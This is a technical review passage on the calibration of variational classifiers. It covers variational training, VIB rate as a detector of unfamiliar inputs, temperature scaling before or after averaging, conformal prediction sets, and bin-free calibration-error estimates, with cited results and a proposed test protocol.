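A variational training objective can improve calibration even if the network never samples a code. In *Variational Classification*, Dhuliawala, Sachan and Allen (2023) used an encoder that gives each image exactly one code, so their classifier has no latent width or sample spread.

They start from an assumption hidden in the softmax layer. Its probabilities are correct if the codes in each class follow certain distributions, such as Gaussians with equal covariances. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and the loss can be lowest when all the codes in a class collapse to a single point. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore gave each class a Gaussian p(z|y), with a learned mean and variances, and computed the class probabilities by Bayes' rule:

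p(y|z) = p(z|y) p(y) / Σ_k p(z|k) p(k)

They then penalised the KL divergence from the actual distribution of codes in each class to that class's Gaussian. They could sample the actual distribution but not compute its density, so they trained a small auxiliary classifier for each class to estimate the ratio of the two densities.

Suppose a classifier models the codes of two equally common classes as one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1, centred at 1 and −1. The log-odds for the first class are then 2z, where z is the code, so a code of 0.5 gives that class a probability of 0.73. This is correct if the codes follow those Gaussians. If training pushes the codes out to about 5 and −5, the predicted class gets a probability above 0.9999, even when a test image's code lands near the wrong value.

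The penalty improved calibration with little change in accuracy, as these averages over five runs show.

| Data and network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, variational | ECE, ordinary | ECE, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 96.2% | 96.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 80.3% | 80.3% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 73.2% | 73.4% | 8.7% | 5.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 59.7% | 59.3% | 12.3% | 7.4% |

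One part of the penalty pulls codes towards regions where their class's Gaussian is dense, and another spreads them out. With only the first part, the ECE of the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 rose to 19.6%. Adding the second part lowered it to 4.8%. The spread that helps here is between the codes of different images in a class, whereas a VIB classifier also spreads the codes of each individual image.

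Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested the classifier on data from new sources. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they trained it on one collection of sentence pairs and tested it on a more varied one. Accuracy was 71.2% with either training method, but the variational objective reduced the ECE from 7.3% to 3.4%. Since there is no sampling, all of these gains must come from the changed training objective and output layer.

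Text classifiers provide similar evidence about the choice of training penalty. In *CUE*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) inserted a small encoder and decoder between a pretrained language model and its classification layer. They first fine-tuned the language model and classification layer for each task, then froze both and trained only the inserted module. The module learns to alter a text's internal representation so that the entropy of the class probabilities rises while the predicted class stays the same, so its objective directly discourages confident predictions.

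One experiment removed a penalty that encourages the latent dimensions to be orthogonal, and another replaced it with the usual KL term. Both measured calibration error with the language model BERT. The KL results come from a single run, while the others are averages over five.

| Task | With orthogonality penalty | Without it | With KL term instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 6.8% | 11.2% | 10.9% |
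| Which of 27 emotions does a comment express? | 3.3% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Which of 6 emotions does a tweet express? | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.2% |

On all four tasks, the orthogonality penalty raised mean entropy but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the grammar task, for example, entropy rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Only the training penalty differed, so the improvement is an effect of regularisation, whether or not the classifier samples codes at prediction time. The KL term gave no clear benefit over using neither penalty.

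### A classifier on frozen VAE codes

The classifiers described so far used labels to learn their codes. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Improving Representation Learning through Variational Autoencoding*, Lin (2022) instead trained a VAE without labels, froze its encoder and trained a small classifier on the codes, as in M1. To make a prediction, this system averages class probabilities over several sampled codes.

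Lin found that the plain encoder often gave unfamiliar images narrow distributions in places that belonged to familiar ones, and the classifier then made overconfident predictions. Catoni and colleagues later observed similarly narrow distributions for unfamiliar images. Lin's solution was to mix the encoder distribution with a broad Gaussian centred at zero:

p(z|x) = r(x) q(z|x) + [1 − r(x)] × broad Gaussian

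The weight r(x) estimates the probability that the image resembles the training data, and it falls as the image's ELBO falls. Lin set it to 0.5 for an ELBO three standard deviations below the validation average, and to 0.05 for the lowest ELBO in the validation set.

Suppose the classifier gives an unfamiliar image a 0.99 probability of being a 7, and codes from the broad Gaussian give each of the ten digits an average probability of 0.1. If r(x) is 0.05, the probability of a 7 falls to 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.14. The broad Gaussian, which the ELBO activates, causes almost all of this drop in confidence, and the original latent width contributes almost nothing.

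After training on MNIST, this system gave low confidence to random noise, photographs and handwritten characters from other alphabets. An ordinary network, a network with Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of three networks gave high confidence to many of these images. The result supports Lin's treatment of unfamiliar images but is not evidence that a standard VAE's codes would produce the same low confidence.

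The system was also well calibrated on familiar data. When Lin used only 55 labelled digits for training, the system's accuracy closely matched its confidence, and it was more accurate than the three alternatives. On a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, however, better calibration came with lower accuracy.

| Classifier | Accuracy on skin lesions |
|---|---|
| Frozen VAE with sampled codes | 74.9% |
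| Ordinary network | 82.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.3% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 84.0% |

Only 65.5% of the ensemble's predictions with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct. In a small random sample of images, the ensemble made four mistakes, three of them with confidence above 0.8. The VAE system made seven mistakes in a sample of the same size, all with confidence of 0.61 or less. Lin argues that this makes the VAE system safer.

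That conclusion needs stronger evidence, because the VAE system would make about 250 mistakes per 1,000 lesions and the ensemble about 160. Log loss or the Brier score would reflect both accuracy and calibration, but Lin assessed calibration only with plots. For a clinic that refers uncertain cases to a doctor, the useful comparison would be how many mistakes remain after each system refers the same share of patients.

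It is also unclear why calibration improved. A frozen encoder that has never seen the labels makes it harder for the classifier to overfit them. Lin did not test the same classifier on the mean code instead of sampled codes, so this regularisation could account for much of the gain.

### The rate as a detection signal

Sampling may be unnecessary for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the rate can be high even when all the sampled codes lead to the same class. In the FashionMNIST study, Alemi and colleagues learned the reference distribution r(z) as a mixture of 200 Gaussians, so it could fit the regions where codes of real clothing images occur.

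The table shows how well several signals distinguished ordinary test images from four kinds of unfamiliar image, measured by AUROC. "Softened" means that the ordinary network's logits were divided by 100, a fixed number not fitted to data.

| Unfamiliar images | Entropy, ordinary network | Entropy, softened | Entropy, VIB | Rate, VIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.6% |
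| Handwritten digits | 73.2% | 88.9% | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Clothing flipped left to right | 66.0% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Clothing flipped upside down | 85.6% | 92.1% | 86.4% | 89.7% |

The rate was better than the VIB classifier's entropy in all four tests. Compared with the softened network, it was better on digits and slightly better on left-right flips, but worse on noise and upside-down clothing. The softened network is a simple competitor. If the logits are small compared with 100, its entropy is approximately

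log K − (variance of the K logits) / 20,000

where K is the number of classes. Ranking images by this entropy is therefore much the same as ranking them by how similar their logits are. An ordinary network can provide this signal without latent codes.

Left-right flips were hard to detect partly because many garments look almost the same in a mirror. Most shoes in FashionMNIST point left, however, and the rate rose markedly when Alemi and colleagues flipped footwear. A high rate can also indicate a rare but valid image. In a version with two-dimensional codes, only five of the ten images with the highest rates were upside down. Two of the others each showed two pairs of trousers, and the classifier labelled both images correctly.

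These results did not hold in a later comparison on a harder data set. In *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested how well each could detect images from SVHN and CIFAR-100. A plain VIB classifier did much worse than an ordinary network.

| Classifier | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
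|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.2% | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| Plain VIB | 95.9% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.6% | 97.0% | 91.6% |
| Distance-aware bottleneck | 95.9% | 98.6% | 92.2% |

The last row is their own method. It replaces the reference distribution with a codebook of k Gaussians, each of which represents a group of training images. The uncertainty score for an image x is its average KL divergence from these Gaussians:

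score(x) = Σ_j π_j(x) KL(q(z|x) ‖ q_j(z))

The weights π_j(x) are largest for the nearest Gaussians. All the terms have exact formulas, so computing the score takes one pass through the network and no sampled codes. With k = 1, the training objective reduces to that of a VIB classifier.

A one-dimensional example shows why several Gaussians can help. Suppose half the training images have encoder distributions centred at 2 and half at −2, all with variance 1. The best single Gaussian fit has mean 0 and variance 5. Measured against it, a training image has a rate of 0.80 nats and an unfamiliar image with an encoder distribution centred at 0 and variance 1 has a rate of 0.40, so the unfamiliar image looks more typical than any training image. If the score is instead the average KL divergence from a codebook containing both groups, weighted by exp(−KL), a training image scores about 0.003 and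 the unfamiliar one scores 2.

This can't fully explain the plain VIB classifier's poor result, because that classifier also used a mixture of ten Gaussians. Apostolopoulou and colleagues attribute their improvement partly to the training procedure. Their method compares whole encoder distributions with the codebook and alternates between assigning images to Gaussians and updating the network. By contrast, the plain VIB classifier fits its mixture to sampled codes by gradient descent.

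Their score also detected errors well, with an AUROC of 93.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.1% for the ensemble. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 86.8% and the ensemble's was 86.1%, although the ensemble had higher classification accuracy, at 78.4% compared with 76.1%. Apostolopoulou and colleagues call this measure "calibration AUROC", but it corresponds to the error test, not the frequency test. Their classifier does not use the score to adjust its class probabilities, so an image can have a high uncertainty score and still receive a confident prediction.

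The other experiments give little reason to expect variational training itself to improve detection. On CIFAR-10, the original network in Jordahn and Olmos's study detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 89.1%. Their variational classifier with 128 dimensions scored 77.5% with one code and 82.1% when averaging over ten. Jordahn and Olmos conclude that training with random codes doesn't teach a model about kinds of images it has never seen. Dhuliawala and colleagues found almost no difference between their classifier and an ordinary one, with respective AUROCs of 93% and 92% for SVHN and 86% and 88% for CIFAR-100.

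### Latent sampling in a regression model

A regression study separates latent sampling from another source of randomness more clearly than these classification experiments do. In *A Variational Latent-Space Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Spectral Image Emulation* (2026), Ben Azizi, Guilloteau and colleagues trained networks that take physical quantities, such as leaf area and chlorophyll content, and predict the light that vegetation or the sea reflects at many wavelengths. They first trained a VAE on the spectra, then replaced its encoder with a network that maps the physical quantities to a Gaussian over latent codes.

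Each 90% interval was calculated from the mean and standard deviation of 50 random predictions of the same value. The randomness came from sampled codes, Monte Carlo dropout or both. One model treated each pixel separately and the other processed whole images. This table gives the percentage of true values inside the intervals, which should be 90%.

| Source of randomness | Simulated data, pixel model | Simulated data, image model | Satellite data, pixel model | Satellite data, image model |
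|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled codes | 83.3% | 44.7% | 22.6% | 38.7% |
| Dropout | 97.3% | 89.7% | 28.8% | 67.1% |
| Both | 99.2% | 92.6% | 48.6% | 69.9% |

With sampled codes alone, the pixel model's intervals were slightly too narrow on simulated data and far too narrow on satellite data. If its errors were Gaussian with a constant spread, the intervals would need to be about 1.2 times as wide for simulated data and 5.7 times as wide for satellite data. The image model's intervals were much too narrow even on simulated data, so unfamiliar inputs can't be the only cause.

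Ben Azizi and colleagues give two reasons for the low coverage in the satellite test. The test included land and cloud pixels, which lacked the physical inputs and which the researchers had excluded when training the pixel model. The intervals also omit errors from the sensor and the atmosphere. In classification, by contrast, the softmax output from even a single code can represent randomness in the label.

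The KL weight never exceeded 0.001, which may also have made the intervals too narrow. In the linear VAE with w = 2 and v = 1, reducing the KL weight from 1 to 0.001 shrinks the latent width from 0.45 to 0.016. The low coverage could therefore be due to the small KL weight as much as to a general weakness of latent sampling.

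## How can the probabilities be corrected and tested?

If a sampled classifier is too confident or too cautious, a user can often correct much of the problem without retraining, by fitting one number on held-out data. The user should fit this number to the averaged probability, because correcting the individual samples can make their average worse. To find out whether sampling itself helps, the user also has to compare the sampled forecast with the forecast from the mean code, after correcting both in the same way.

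### Temperature scaling, step by step

For a classifier that averages over S codes, temperature scaling works as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder and classifier, and set aside labelled inputs that played no part in training.
2. For each of these inputs, draw S codes and average the class probabilities to get p_1, ..., p_K.
3. Replace each p_c with p_c^(1/T) / Σ_k p_k^(1/T).
4. Choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out labels.
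5. Use the same S and T for new inputs.

Step 3 is the same as dividing the logarithms of the averaged probabilities by the temperature T and then applying the softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Averaging over more codes tends to lower confidence, so a temperature fitted with ten codes may be wrong when only one is used.

Rahaman and Thiery found that fitting the temperature on training images did not improve calibration. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) varied the size of the held-out set used to fit the temperature, testing ensembles that classified images, graphs, tables and text. Too few held-out examples made the temperature unstable, while too many left less data for training. Holding out 1% to 5% of the data usually worked best.

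### Scaling before or after averaging

A user can also divide each sample's logits by a temperature before averaging. The result then depends on whether the user fits the temperature to single samples or to their average.

Suppose every digit in a held-out set has two equally likely codes, one giving the predicted class a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. The average is 0.75, but the predicted class is correct 85% of the time.

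| Method | Fitted T | Probabilities from the two codes | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | – | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Fit T to single codes, then average | 1.02 | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Scale before averaging, with T fitted to the average | 0.46 | 0.99 and 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Average first, then scale | 0.63 | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.85 |

The best temperature T for single codes is almost exactly 1, so using it leaves the averaged forecast underconfident. Both methods that fit T to the averaged forecast correct this underconfidence, because they minimise the log loss of the forecast the user receives.

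Rahaman and Thiery found the same problem in an ensemble of networks trained on CIFAR-100:

| Forecast | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average of the unscaled networks, then scaled | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Scaling each network separately made the networks well calibrated but more than doubled the calibration error of their average.

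When the temperature is fitted to the average, applying it before or after averaging makes little difference. Rahaman and Thiery found that the two versions perform comparably, as did Fredsgaard and Schmidt. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) also reports small differences in log loss, with scaling before averaging slightly better in most cases.

Scaling can change the predicted class if it is done before averaging, but never if it is done after. Suppose the only classes are "4" and "9", and three codes give "4" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.57, so the prediction is "4". Dividing the logits by 0.2 before averaging lowers the average to 0.41, which changes the prediction to "9".

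Temperature scaling does not always improve calibration. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that a shared temperature improved calibration on images, tables and text but could worsen it on a small set of graphs. When they stopped training once the log loss of the averaged prediction stopped improving, temperature scaling brought no significant further benefit. Someone training a sampled classifier could likewise monitor the log loss of the averaged probability.

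### What one temperature can't do

With two classes, applying a single temperature to the averaged probability doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so it can't improve the detection of mistakes.

With more than two classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence, but the new ranking isn't based on which predictions are more likely to be wrong. For example, suppose two inputs have class probabilities of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). The classifier is slightly more confident about the first. At T = 0.5 the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so it is more confident about the second.

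A temperature fitted on one kind of data may also be unsuitable for another. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers on ordinary photographs and on copies damaged by noise, blur and simulated weather. The table shows the ECE for two of their networks.

| Test images | No scaling | One temperature | Input-dependent temperature |
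|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 corrupted, ResNet-50 | 18.5% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 5.8% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-100 corrupted, Wide ResNet | 18.6% | 12.3% | 12.2% |

A single temperature, chosen for ordinary photographs, reduced the error on corrupted images but left much of it. The temperature could not reflect the ResNet's drop in accuracy from 93% to 71% on those images.

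The last column comes from a method that predicts a separate temperature for each input. Joy and colleagues froze an ordinary classifier and trained a small VAE on its internal features, with a separate Gaussian prior over codes for each class. For a new image, the method computes the log-likelihood of its latent code under each Gaussian, and a small network turns these log-likelihoods into a temperature. If two images both have a logit difference of 2 between two classes, the one with a temperature of 0.8 gets a probability of 0.92 for the higher-scoring class, and the one with a temperature of 2 gets 0.73.

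The VAE and the temperature network were trained on held-out images because almost every prediction on the training images is correct. On those images, the best temperature would be close to zero nearly everywhere, so the network could not learn when to lower confidence.

The temperature depends on where the code lies relative to the classes, not on the latent width. A VAE can therefore help with calibration even if its latent width is a poor measure of uncertainty. However, the gains over a single temperature were modest, and several were within the variation between training runs. The Wide ResNet barely benefited on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

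### Scaling disagreement separately

*JUCAL* uses two constants to calibrate an ensemble. One is a temperature, c₁, and the other, c₂, changes how much the members disagree. If f_s is the vector of logits from member s and f̄ is the mean over all members, the corrected forecast is

p = (1/S) Σ_s softmax([f̄ + c₂(f_s − f̄)] / c₁)

The user chooses the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out data. Setting c₂ = 1 gives ordinary scaling before averaging, and setting c₂ = 0 removes all disagreement.

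The same formula works for sampled codes. If the classifier is a linear layer with a softmax, multiplying the logits' deviations from their mean by c₂ is equivalent to multiplying the latent width by c₂. For two classes, the probit approximation gives

averaged probability ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), with T = √(c₁² + πc₂²v/8)

where m and v are the mean and variance of the logit across codes. The constants c₁ and c₂ therefore have different effects only if v varies between inputs. Suppose two inputs both have m = 2, but v is 0.1 for one and 4 for the other. With c₁ = c₂ = 1, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.78. With c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 2, they become 0.90 and 0.68. A single temperature applied after averaging would move both in the same direction.

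*JUCAL* reports tests on six text-classification tasks, using language models fine-tuned on all the data or 10% of it. With ensembles of 50 models, the two-constant method had a lower log loss than the uncalibrated and temperature-scaled ensembles in all 12 cases. It also ranked inputs better, while temperature scaling after averaging left the ranking unchanged.

With more training data, the estimated epistemic uncertainty of the 50-model ensembles fell on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. This supports calling the two estimates "epistemic" and "aleatoric" when the models in an ensemble are trained separately. For sampled codes, scaling the disagreement by c₂ could improve the probabilities, but it would not make the disagreement a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

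### When the spread is too small

More samples give a more precise estimate of the model's spread, even if that spread is wrong. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) provides an example from regression. Its model predicts a learned numerical representation of the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. The model draws a latent code from a Gaussian that depends on the visible parts, so different codes lead to different predictions.

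They used 50 samples to estimate a mean and standard deviation for each predicted number. For quantiles from 5% to 95%, they compared the share of true values expected to fall below the predicted quantile with the share that did. The average gap was 0.180, and the predictions varied too little. Multiplying all the standard deviations by one factor, fitted on 500 images, reduced the gap to 0.068 on another 500.

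In a separate test on 300 images, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 50 reduced the gap only from 0.184 to 0.181, so sampling error was a minor part of the problem. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the spread was too small because it left out the observation noise assumed by the model.

The spread contained some information about the errors. After rescaling, the negative log-likelihood was 0.63, compared with 0.98 for a baseline that used the same mean predictions and a constant variance. But the correlation between spread and error was only 0.33 across all image patches and averaged 0.16 within an image. Rescaling corrected the overall size of the spread, but the spread was still a weak guide to the size of individual errors.

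### What conformal prediction sets guarantee

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of possible classes, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one. A simple version for 90% coverage works as follows:

1. For each of 999 held-out digits, compute a score of 1 minus the probability given to the true class.
2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new digit, include every class for which 1 minus its probability is no greater than the threshold.

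If the new digit comes from the same source as the held-out ones, the score of its true class is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. That score therefore falls at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time, even if the class probabilities are inaccurate.

For the same reason, users can't tell from the sets whether the probabilities are calibrated. In the earlier example, the predicted class had a probability of 0.75 before scaling and 0.85 afterwards, and was correct 85% of the time. With a large held-out set and a coverage target of 80%, the conformal set contains only the predicted class both before and after scaling.

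Better probabilities can still make the sets smaller and therefore more useful. *JUCAL* reports cutting the average size of the sets needed to reach a chosen coverage by up to 20%.

The guarantee is also an average over inputs. Coverage could be 98% for the clearest four-fifths of digit images and 58% for the rest, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee no longer applies if new images are more blurred than the held-out ones. If an image doesn't show a digit, such as a photograph of a shoe, no set of digits can contain the correct label.

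### Estimating calibration error without bins

Extending the binned calibration error from the top class to all classes would require bins for whole probability vectors, and the number of bins grows rapidly with the number of classes. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 vectors for two classes and 92,378 for ten, so most bins for ten classes would be empty in a test set of 10,000 images.

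Thompson and Desai propose a measure that uses more of each probability vector. They group predictions by entropy, sort each vector from largest to smallest probability, and average the sorted vectors in each group. They compare the entropy of this average with the entropy of the observed frequencies at which the true class ranked first, second and so on. In simulations with perfectly calibrated predictions, the difference approached zero as the sample grew. But a difference of zero doesn't guarantee calibration. If a two-class classifier always gives its top class a probability of 0.8 but is right only 20% of the time, the two entropies are equal.

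Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins by training a second model to correct the classifier's probabilities. They divide the test data into five parts, train the correction on four and evaluate it on the fifth, then repeat this for every part. Let f_c be the original probability of class c, g_c the corrected one, and y_c equal 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The estimated error is the average over inputs of

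Σ_c sign(g_c − f_c)(y_c − f_c)

The sign is 1 if the correction raises the probability, −1 if it lowers it and 0 otherwise. The estimated quantity is the total absolute gap between the stated probabilities and the true class frequencies among inputs with the same stated probabilities.

The digits with a probability of 0.75 have an accuracy of 85%, so the true gap for the predicted class is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. If the correction raises 0.75 to 0.80, the estimate averages the full 0.10, even though the correction covers only half the gap. If the correction lowers the probability instead, the estimate averages −0.10. On average, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true error.

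Berta and colleagues start with temperature scaling and use decision trees to learn the remaining corrections. To test this as an estimator of calibration error, they took real classifiers' predictions for tabular data and generated new labels from known probabilities, so they knew the true error. For 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, their method was the most accurate of five estimators. It typically recovered about 72% of the total absolute error and rarely overestimated it. An existing method based on smoothing overestimated the error in 99% of cases.

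A high estimate is therefore evidence that a classifier is miscalibrated, but a low one doesn't prove that it is calibrated. With two classes, the method can also estimate overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which would help show when averaging over codes has lowered confidence too far.

### A test protocol

The following experiment would separate the effects of variational training, sampling and recalibration:

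1. Divide the labelled data into training, calibration and test sets. Train a VIB classifier and an ordinary network with as similar a design as possible, then freeze their weights.
2. For each calibration and test input, compute the VIB classifier's probabilities from the mean code, from one sampled code and from the average over 100 codes.
3. Fit a separate temperature to each of these forecasts and to the ordinary network on the calibration set.
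4. On the test set, report accuracy, log loss, calibration error and the AUROC for detecting mistakes, before and after scaling.
5. Repeat the test on ambiguous, corrupted and unfamiliar inputs, using the temperatures fitted on ordinary data.
6. Retrain with several KL weights and training-set sizes, using several random starting points for each.

Comparing the ordinary network with the VIB classifier's mean code shows the effect of variational training, since neither forecast uses sampling. Comparing the mean code with the average over 100 codes shows the effect of sampling. Suppose the log loss before temperature scaling is 0.40 for the mean code and 0.36 for the average. If both fall to 0.35 after scaling, sampling adds no benefit beyond temperature scaling, which takes less computation. If they fall to 0.38 and 0.34, the spread across samples probably differs between inputs in a useful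 way.

Averaging forecasts over 100 codes instead of using one should lower the log loss in any case, so calibration error is more informative for comparing the two. If single-code forecasts are calibrated but their average is underconfident, the encoder is probably adding noise that doesn't reflect uncertainty about the label.

One way to test whether sample spread helps detect mistakes is to compare inputs with nearly the same confidence, such as 0.80 to 0.85. If using spread to separate mistakes from correct predictions gives an AUROC near 50% within such groups, spread adds little information beyond confidence. This test needs many mistakes, and a classifier with 99% accuracy makes only about 100 on 10,000 images.

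Ambiguous digits need labels from several people. If six out of ten readers call a digit a 4, one can compare that share with the averaged probability of a 4. Corrupted digits keep their original labels, so a calibration error that grows with the corruption would show that the probabilities don't adjust to it. For a VAE, one could then test whether adding a scaling variable to the decoder helps. With unfamiliar images, one can only test whether entropy, spread or rate separates them from ordinary inputs.

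Changing the KL weight tests whether spread depends mainly on a training setting. If a hundredfold increase makes the spread about ten times larger while accuracy and log loss hardly change, the size of the spread carries little information about the input. The training-set test keeps the KL weight fixed and compares, for example, training on 600 digits with training on 60,000. If the error rate falls sharply but the spread stays the same, the spread does not measure uncertainty that more data can reduce. Training five ordinary networks at each size would be a useful comparison, since their disagreement should fall as more data better determines the correct predictions.
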